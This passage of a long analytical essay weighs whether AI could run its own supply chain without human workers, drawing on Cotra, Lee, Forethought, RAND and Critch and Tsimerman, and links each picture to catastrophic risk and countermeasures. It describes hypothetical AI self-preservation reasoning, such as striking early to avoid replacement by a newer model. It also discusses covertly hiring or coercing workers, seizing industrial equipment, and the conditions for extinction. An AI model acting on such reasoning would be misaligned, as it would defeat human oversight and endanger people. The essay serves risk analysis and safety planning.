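| More manual workers | about 2× | People whose desk jobs AI has taken over move into physical work |
| Together | about 10× | The product is 12, rounded down |

The first figure comes from studies of how much output differs between workers in the same job. In one, covering mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times as much. If performance follows a bell curve, the best worker in about 740 is three standard deviations above the average and would produce 1.6 times as much. A second study gives 1.9 times. For firms, the estimate goes only two standard deviations above the average, because an AI could quickly improve a firm's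 planning but not its equipment. On that basis, three papers imply gains of 1.7 to 3.7 times.

Multiplying the three figures assumes that they are independent and that the workers have enough machines. Some well-run firms probably do well partly because they employ good workers, so the estimate may count that gain twice. The assumption about machines matters more. Suppose labour and equipment each account for about half of production costs. In the usual economic model, output then grows with the square root of each. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, amount to four times the labour, but with the same equipment they would make only twice as much. With the threefold gain from better management, output would rise sixfold instead of twelvefold. The shortfall would be smaller in plants that now close at night, because the extra workers could staff another shift, but this wouldn't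 help with equipment that already runs all night, such as silicon furnaces.

The estimate could also be too low. A reader of the crossposted essay objected that worker quality has a "fat tail", meaning that a few people are many times better than the rest. Forethought cites a study in which workers one, two and three standard deviations above average were 2, 7 and 25 times as productive as the median. How much of this gap an AI could close depends on why the best workers are better. Through an earpiece, it could give a less skilled electrician an expert's judgement, but not an expert's steady hands.

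Binder expects a slower start. In his model, overall production takes several years to double after AGI arrives. The model keeps production methods as they were in 2017, so it leaves out the gains from better management and better-instructed workers that make up most of Forethought's tenfold increase. But he too expects people to matter at first. Investors would bid up machinery prices and construction wages, idle factories would become worth running, and more people might crowd into factories while the boom lasted.

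Human workers don't have to be manufactured, they heal, and they last for decades. American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, about what it would cost to have a humanoid robot do the same work at a tenth of a person's speed. But people also sleep, get hurt and can refuse. Lee doubts that people would tolerate wearing a camera and an earpiece and doing exactly what an AI told them, and hopes they wouldn't. Davidson and Hadshar say that workers directed this way might lose some freedom, and that the speed of this stage would depend partly on regulation and on how well people adapted.

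Directing people also works only if the AI knows what to tell them. In his debate with Cotra, Lee supposes that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep one particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. A sufficiently capable AI might also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. If she is right, an AI could run a chip plant with unskilled workers, but if Lee is right, it would depend for a long time on skilled workers, who would be much harder to replace.

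### How many people it would need

Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to go through the whole supply chain, count the people and machines each step depends on, and track how the number of people changes. A smaller workforce would also make it easier for an AI to take over, since it would have fewer people to bribe or coerce.

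Cotra asks Lee whether a thousand people doing unskilled work under an AI's direction might be enough, well before AI could do without human workers. He agrees that a society run this way could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra explains that she means thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, much as someone in a nearly automated factory still moves things around. Lee still disagrees because too many jobs need a person, and those jobs are scattered across the world's mines, forests and cable routes. He isn't sure whether they add up to millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

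Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of a job, with firms hiring a person for the remainder and then expanding the whole system. If the work now takes 30 million people, it would still need 1.5 million once machines did 95% of it, and 300,000 at 99%. Reducing that to 3,000 would require machines to do 99.99%. Lee remembers people making a similar extrapolation about Waymo's self-driving cars. Ten years ago the software handled 99% of cases correctly, and observers tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which proved very hard.

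Growth would offset the reduction in workers from automation. At 95% automation, an economy 20 times as large would again employ 30 million people, as would one 100 times as large at 99%. Binder argues that people could do one task in 20 without holding up 20-fold growth, but the economy could still need as many workers as before, even as they did a smaller share of the work.

An AI could multiply before expanding its industry. Cotra suggests that it could first make itself more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. This would delay the need for more hardware, but someone would still have to maintain the hardware it already had.

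These percentages assume that the remaining hours can be added together, but Lee argues, using the mine in Chile, that they can't. Suppose the supply chain has 20,000 sites and each needs one person present at all times. A week has 168 hours, so with a 40-hour working week each site needs 4.2 people, or 84,000 in all, even if each person has only ten minutes of real work a day. An AI could reduce the number by making fewer kinds of product at fewer sites, or by designing equipment whose faults could wait two days for a travelling crew. Lee's doubt about a workforce of thousands seems well founded for today's economy, but weaker for one that an AI had rebuilt to need little attention.

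Two general-purpose robots at each of the same sites would total 40,000, fewer than the roughly 54,000 humanoids that makers have shipped since the start of 2025. The difficulty would be quality, because these robots would have to be durable and do the jobs that no other machine could do.

Lee and Cotra disagree about which signs would show that AI is becoming self-sufficient. Lee treats humanoids as the early sign. If robots in general improve quickly but firms buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain, whatever the machines look like, though she grants that the last part of that automation might need humanoids or something more exotic. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra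 also expects an awkward transition in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without people.

### Machines that already exist

Owners may hand over control of their machines, as Google did with its cooling plant and mining companies did with their haul trucks. Each decision gives an AI more equipment to run without creating a reason to build a humanoid.

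An AI might also take control of industrial equipment without permission. In 2026 AI agents accessed outside computer systems without permission, but that is not evidence that they could run a physical plant. Much industrial equipment sends readings over a network but accepts no commands from it. Some accepts commands only within limits that its local controller enforces, and hand valves and emergency stops work without any connection. Someone who took over a hundred welding robots would still need people to bring them car doors to weld. Stopping a plant is much easier than keeping it running, so unauthorised access would be more useful for sabotage than for production.

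Control of whole factories would be more useful, because factories can change what they make. Forethought expects owners to convert existing plants to making robots, which would let robot numbers grow quickly before anyone had to build new factories. Davidson and Hadshar cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods whose numbers doubled about every two years when demand was high enough. Humanoid makers will probably ship around 50,000 robots in 2026, and at that growth rate they would reach 10 million a year after about 15 years. Lee similarly allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to a hundred million robots or more. Binder describes a much faster boom, from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years, but he assumes that AGI has already arrived and that investors are pouring money into automated factories. Even then, he expects machine tools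 to be scarce at the start.

Mines are slower to change than factories. In the discussion of Forethought's essay, one reader cited an average of more than ten years to explore a deposit and show that it is worth mining, 1.8 years to plan the mine and get permits, and 2.6 years to build it and start production. Forethought replied that bureaucracy causes some of the delay, and that a three-year build need not limit growth, because an economy whose robots doubled every year could open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. This argument holds once there are plenty of robots, but at the beginning an AI would depend on existing mines and the trucks, roads and towns that serve them.

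### Would equipment made for people keep humanoids in use?

Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the first robots to be humanoids, because manufacturers now design most physical equipment for human workers. They expect other forms to take over later, as equipment no longer has to suit people. The worry is that the early choice might persist. If millions of humanoids were at work, toolmakers would design for them, which would give other buyers a reason to choose humanoids too.

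Whether that happened would depend largely on growth. Suppose humanoids can run an old plant for $12 million a year, and a plant designed only for machines would cost $80 million to build and $8 million a year to run. Scrapping the old plant early would save $4 million a year, so the new one would take 20 years to pay for itself, and the owner would probably keep the old plant and its humanoids. But anyone who needed extra capacity would choose the new design if it was also cheaper to build than a copy of the old one. In an economy growing at 3% a year, the old plants would still be more than half of the total after 20 years if nobody scrapped any, but in one that doubled every year they would soon be a tiny share. The newer plants might not hold anyone to a bad choice for long either, since a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure, a point Binder discusses in Forethought's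 *How fast is post-AGI growth?*

The humanoid stage might not happen. In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar say people may keep operating the old machines while factories make new ones for robots. Robots would then never need to fit human workstations, because people would use those workstations until they became obsolete. Driverless trucks arrived in much this way, with people driving the older trucks until their owners replaced or converted them. Binder compares robots to today's programming agents, which write code without typing on a keyboard.

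This route needs people who are willing to keep working. Without them, an AI would need humanoids to run the old equipment or would have to abandon it. But as long as people remained on site, engineers would have to keep the aisles, lighting, guards and safe speeds that people need. A long first stage could therefore delay the move to equipment designed without regard for human workers, even if nobody built humanoids.

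### Could very small machines come first?

Forethought's order of stages assumes plentiful AI about as capable as the best human experts, but no stronger. A superintelligence might not follow it. Cotra treats a jump from superintelligence straight to tiny self-replicating machines as a separate route to self-sufficiency, and she finds it hard to argue that its probability is very low. In her own essay, she suggests AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, as bacteria do, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee thinks a sufficiently clever AI would probably find a way, though it might take decades. He says engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

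A reader of Forethought's essay proposed large robots made of living tissue as a halfway step. An AI would design insects the size of fruit flies that doubled in number every two days, then have them merge into bigger animals through something like metamorphosis. A thousand insects of one milligram each weigh a gram. To reach the mass of ten billion 100-kilogram animals, their total mass would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁵, which takes about 50 doublings, or 100 days.

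The arithmetic is right, but several steps in the biology are doubtful. Metamorphosis changes the body of a single insect, and Forethought replied that millions of insects joining into one animal would be a big jump from that. Larger and more sophisticated animals reproduce more slowly, and the reader gave no reason to think the new ones would be different. It is also unclear how the new animals would take instructions. Another reader thought that any AI that understood biology deeply enough to design them would not need an industrial explosion.

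A third reader described two problems with controlling such organisms, neither of which applies to a haul truck. Making whatever substance the AI wanted would use an organism's energy, so mutants that didn't make it would grow faster and take over. If the AI designed the organisms so that they couldn't evolve, their parasites and predators still could.

Davidson granted that the world might skip robots and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology. Doing without human workers would be harder. Cotra imagines an AI in a data centre directing people and robots through the laboratory research needed to develop this technology. Until that research succeeded, other people would have to keep the data centre running.

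The living robots would not remove the need for general-purpose bodies either, because their proposer wanted them to build ordinary mines and factories. They would be general-purpose bodies that an AI grows instead of assembling.

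## What each picture means for catastrophic risk

An AI that needs people to keep its hardware running has a reason not to kill them all. The kind of machines the AI would need to replace people partly determines how long that protection lasts and whether anyone would notice it ending.

### Why an AI might have to wait

Cotra's argument that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before wiping out humanity rests on four premises:

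1. The AI wants to keep running, either for its own sake or because it could not achieve its goals otherwise.
2. Its hardware needs power, repairs and eventually replacement.
3. People do some of that work, and the AI has no machines that could take over from them in time.
4. The AI understands this and acts accordingly.

If all four are true, the AI will not kill everyone. It might still kill a great many people, or take control of governments and keep people working. Cotra therefore warns against delaying safety measures until a self-sufficient AI obviously exists.

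It is hard to dispute that the hardware would need upkeep, which Cotra compares to a living body's constant work against decay. To keep growing, the AIs would also have to find new materials, adapt to heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

But an AI wouldn't need all of that on the day people disappeared, as long as it could keep running until it had built what it lacked. Suppose it had a data centre with its own solar panels, and a tenth of the remaining servers failed each year. It would still have 59% of them after five years and 12% after 20. If its robots could build a working supply chain before too many servers failed, it would survive. General-purpose bodies would be especially useful here, because an AI with few machines and no working factories could not build a special machine for each job.

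The AI could also misjudge whether it can manage without people. Suppose it had to take over 1,000 essential jobs and was 99.9% sure it could do each one. If the risks were independent, the chance that it could do all of them would be only about 37%. It could practise at single sites and fix some failures afterwards, but some shortages might appear only when every site had lost its workers. A cautious AI would want to be much surer than this. An overconfident one might kill everyone and then break down, which would be just as bad for us.

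Even an AI that judged its chances correctly might not wait. Suppose it thought it had a 20% chance of surviving without people, but only a 10% chance of avoiding replacement by a newer model if it waited. Acting at once would look better than waiting. Dependence on people therefore deters an AI that feels secure more than it deters one that expects people to shut it down.

### RAND's conditions for extinction

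An AI that doesn't care whether it lasts would seem to escape the argument altogether. But a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, suggests that even this AI would need to manage without people for a while. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change. None of the three scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely hard to carry out.

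According to the team, an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted that as a goal, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept operating without human support. The Sociable reports that the study concluded AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone gave it that purpose, enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

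Vermeer and Cotra give different reasons for the last condition. Cotra is thinking of an AI that wants a future, whereas Vermeer points out that some people would survive the collapse of society, so the AI would still have to kill them after its human helpers had gone. Doing so would require much less than self-sufficiency. An AI could run for a few years on existing servers and stored spare parts without mining quartz. If it had already gained lasting control over people, it could take as long as it liked while they kept its hardware running. The study therefore supports the claim that extinction would be difficult, but it doesn't show that an AI would first need a complete industrial economy.

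### When a few people would be enough

Even if AI needs people, that protects only as many people as it needs. Cotra thinks that if that number fell to the thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to support an AI takeover.

The risk would also depend on which people a superintelligence needed. The blogger dnhkng, like Lee, points to chip makers' unwritten knowledge, and argues that reliance on it would keep a superintelligence on a "silicon leash" for at least a decade. Even total surveillance, he writes, would not reveal why an expert senses that something is wrong with a production run. If he is right, threats would be a poor way to run a chip plant, since experts could withhold their judgement and no one could prove it.

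But the AI might not have to threaten anyone. Most people who work in chip plants do so for pay, and they might not know that an AI was directing the company or what it intended. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, pointed out that he could earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people for physical work in cities he would never visit. An AI could presumably do the same. Its dependence on human experts would restrain it only if they knew what they were supporting and enough of them refused.

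### Two forecasts

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and she thinks it is more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep living, growing and evolving for centuries. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of slower suppliers.

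Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%. He points out that Waymo already has working self-driving technology, but he expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless.

They disagree less about intelligence. According to Cotra, Lee said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but that there would not be enough physical bodies for it to operate. If Lee is right, a very capable AI could exist for decades while still needing people. People would have more time to discover and correct any dangerous goals, but the AI would also have more time to gain influence over the people it relied on. On Cotra's timeline, both would have little time.

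These are personal judgements about something with no close precedent, and Lee calls his a strong intuition.

### If general-purpose bodies are needed

If Lee is right that AI will need people until there are many good humanoids, people could see the danger coming, because factories would have to make the robots and buyers would have to find work for them. The 10 to 20 years he allows for scaling up production would also give people time to respond.

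In a discussion on Understanding AI, Lee argues that a hostile AI would find it hard to build a robot army quietly. Even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would also have to recruit skilled workers, some of whom would work out what they were building and report it. Building on a remote island would require ports and airports first, and the sudden deliveries would attract attention. Lee concludes that anyone but a government would be noticed and stopped long before becoming a global threat.

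*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, accepts that ordinary robots would be easy to notice but still considers them a threat. Its author says that an AI would need robots that could run an economy only if it wanted to survive in a world without people. Without any robots, it could still destroy itself along with humanity or rule over people.

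The author argues that nanotechnology would suit this purpose best because an AI could build it quickly and in secret. But an AI that gained control of one country could use ordinary robots instead. The author expects these to include humanoids, mainly to operate machines designed for people, and considers chip plants the hardest part. The essay suggests that building this infrastructure might take about a year, which seems very optimistic given how long it takes to equip even one car plant. It also acknowledges that the robots' economy would have to grow to about the size of the world's, which would be hard to hide.

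A build-up of machines might not need to be secret. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robotics companies openly run mines and factories that make more robots. Governments see the danger but can't agree on what to do, partly because support for the companies has become a partisan issue. The companies end up at war with their own governments. The story is invented, but it points to a weakness in Lee's argument, because people may watch a build-up happen without stopping it.

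A count of humanoids could also mislead. Many of those sold so far entertain visitors or produce training data, but better control software might make them useful workers without any new factory. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a software update may be enough to make millions of robots serve an adversary. The count would leave out general-purpose robots that aren't humanoid, such as one with wheels and three arms. A better sign would be the number of machines that can both move around and handle objects well, whatever they look like.

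Very small machines would give less warning. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine a superhuman AI inventing microscopic, self-copying factories. They argue that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from existing data, design its technology to tolerate whatever it was still unsure about, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that these methods could greatly speed up research but thinks the invention might still be hard, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

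Kraus also objects that the rest of the world hardly reacts in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Job losses, autonomous weapons and other disruptions might come before superintelligence and could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks. Kraus considers this too sweeping, and neither side seems able to settle the matter in advance.

### If ordinary automation is enough

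If single-purpose machines and a small number of workers can support an AI, the danger may come from purchases that look sensible, such as driverless trucks or software that balances a power grid. This danger doesn't require anyone to build a robot army, and sales of humanoids may stay low throughout.

An AI could also do serious harm through equipment like this. In one RAND scenario, an AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. The water and power systems have no arms or legs and would not appear in any count of robots.

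The sign to watch would instead be how many people the supply chain still needs, which Cotra wants somebody to track. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map, traces the physical supply chain behind AI through 13 countries and more than 60 companies and shows which stages depend on which. Someone could extend a map like this by recording how many people work at each stage, what they do, and who could replace them.

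The share of tasks that are automated would be useful to know but not enough by itself. Two plants might each automate 95% of their work, but one might need a person to clear a fault every hour and the other only once a month. How long each plant could run after everyone left would be a better measure of an AI's dependence on people. A solar farm might last for years, while a silicon furnace would soon run into problems if nobody drained the molten silicon. A sudden rise in how long chip plants, mines and power stations could run unattended would be a stronger warning than a rise in robot sales.

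People would also become more dependent on the machines. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for robot safety, expect owners to redesign workplaces around what machines do well, as they already have in some warehouses and ports. Workers would then lose the practical knowledge needed to run or repair the equipment. The founders compare this to cities built for cars, which planners have struggled for decades to change. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots did most repairs, trained repairers might be scarce after an attack. So even if AI still needed some people, those people might be unable to switch it off without losing their own food and power.

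### Harm as a side effect of industry

An automated economy could kill people without any AI or person intending it. Critch and Tsimerman classify possible extinctions by who intended the killing, and they give this case its own category. In their example, robots gradually become the main producers and consumers, and gain legal rights and votes. People then have little economic or political power. Owners find it more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food, and pollution rises to levels that are toxic to people but harmless to machines. Most of the remaining people starve.

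Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility, not a forecast, and some details are implausible. They imagine that humanoids become commonplace from 2027 and eventually make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. In a city of ten million people, that would take about 200,000 robots, nearly four times the number makers have shipped worldwide since the start of 2025.

The mechanism doesn't depend on those details. Consumer goods nearly disappear from Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries. His result shows what could happen if growth were the only aim and nobody with power objected, though he was not predicting what anyone would choose.

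Rapid growth would also leave little time to react. Suppose machines and their power supplies covered 0.1% of the world's farmland, and that area doubled every year. After five years they would cover only about 3%, which might not seem urgent, but they would cover about half the farmland after nine years and all of it within ten.

General-purpose and single-purpose machines would need land and power in much the same way, so the choice between them offers people little protection. Dependence on human workers offers more, because even whoever ran an economy purely for growth would have a reason to feed its workers, though that reason wouldn't extend to everyone else.

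Self-sufficiency could also make war more likely. Another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories begins with countries whose automated mines, farms and factories let them trade less with each other. Each country then has less to lose from a conflict and expects its neighbours to think the same way, so all of them prepare for war. This could happen even if the machines still needed people.

### Measures that fit each picture

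| If an AI would need | Sign to watch | Measures that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Many general-purpose bodies | Numbers, cost and durability of mobile robots with good hands | Limits on what robots can do, secure software updates, shut-off systems |
| Single-purpose machines and a few workers | How long mines, chip plants and power stations can run unattended | Human-held steps, manual controls, workers trained to use them |
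| Very small machines | Research that could produce them | Controls on AI development and laboratories |

A captured general-purpose robot can do more damage than a specialised one, so Vermeer and colleagues recommend *least functionality*, the computer security principle that a machine should have only the abilities its job requires. A robot that doesn't need to handle objects should have no hands, and one that doesn't need a powerful computer shouldn't have one. They would also consider banning AGI from the on-board controllers of mobile robots, cars and drones, and requiring human approval before an AGI could build or download such a controller.

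Least functionality would slow an AI most if the AI needed general-purpose bodies. If single-purpose machines were enough, the policy could encourage the kind of automation that makes people unnecessary. It would still limit the damage any one captured machine could do, which is the problem Vermeer and colleagues set out to solve. They admit that most restrictions have an economic cost and that governments would struggle to enforce a ban.

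Shut-off systems also have problems. Vermeer and colleagues want mobile robots to have wireless receivers that can put them into a safe mode, in which a robot first avoids people, then avoids critical infrastructure, and then goes somewhere to await repair. They would also allow software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. But Alt and colleagues point out that a permanent network connection is itself a security risk, while without one, stopping a fleet could mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A robot with good hands might also be able to remove its own safety hardware, which a haul truck couldn't do, and this is a reason to put the strictest limits on machines that can use tools.

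Shut-off switches for power stations and chip plants would be easier to find than switches for a million scattered robots, but people would be more reluctant to use them. Google's operators could return their cooling plant to conventional rules at any time. A society could do the same with its electricity grid only if it kept enough people who could run it by hand and paid them to practise.

In the discussion on Understanding AI, Lee proposes keeping AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, which he thinks is a better response than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. Some of his readers went further. One proposed banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers, so that AI would always need people. Another thought one on-site operator for every ten repair robots would be enough. A million such robots working around the clock would require about 420,000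 operators on 40-hour weeks, far more than the thousands that worry Cotra.

The first reader replied that inspectors could recognise a dexterous robot more easily than they could detect a hidden internet connection. Either rule would have to apply worldwide, because anyone who broke it would gain an economic advantage. A third reader objected that keeping AI away from physical work would sacrifice a lot of productivity, and preferred to put the effort into giving AI the right goals.

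A step left to humans also protects people only if those humans can refuse to do it. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a rule that bars AGI from acting on the public without consent. Companies comply by having employees carry out the AI's instructions, although robots could do the same work. The employees do little more than rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, so the rule fails to keep people in charge. An operator supervising ten robots could end up the same way if an AI also chose the repairs, explained why they were necessary and decided whether the operator kept the job. Operators would need independent information and the right to stop work without losing their pay.

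None of this would help much against microscopic machines, which need neither humanoids nor an automated copper mine. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Kraus thinks less drastic measures could also be valuable, such as better security at AI companies and cheap language models that check more capable ones for signs of malice. Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, rejects a complete halt because people care about the benefits of AI. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on chemicals that heat the planet and better monitoring for pandemics. These would all reduce the risk of extinction even if AI never became self-sufficient.
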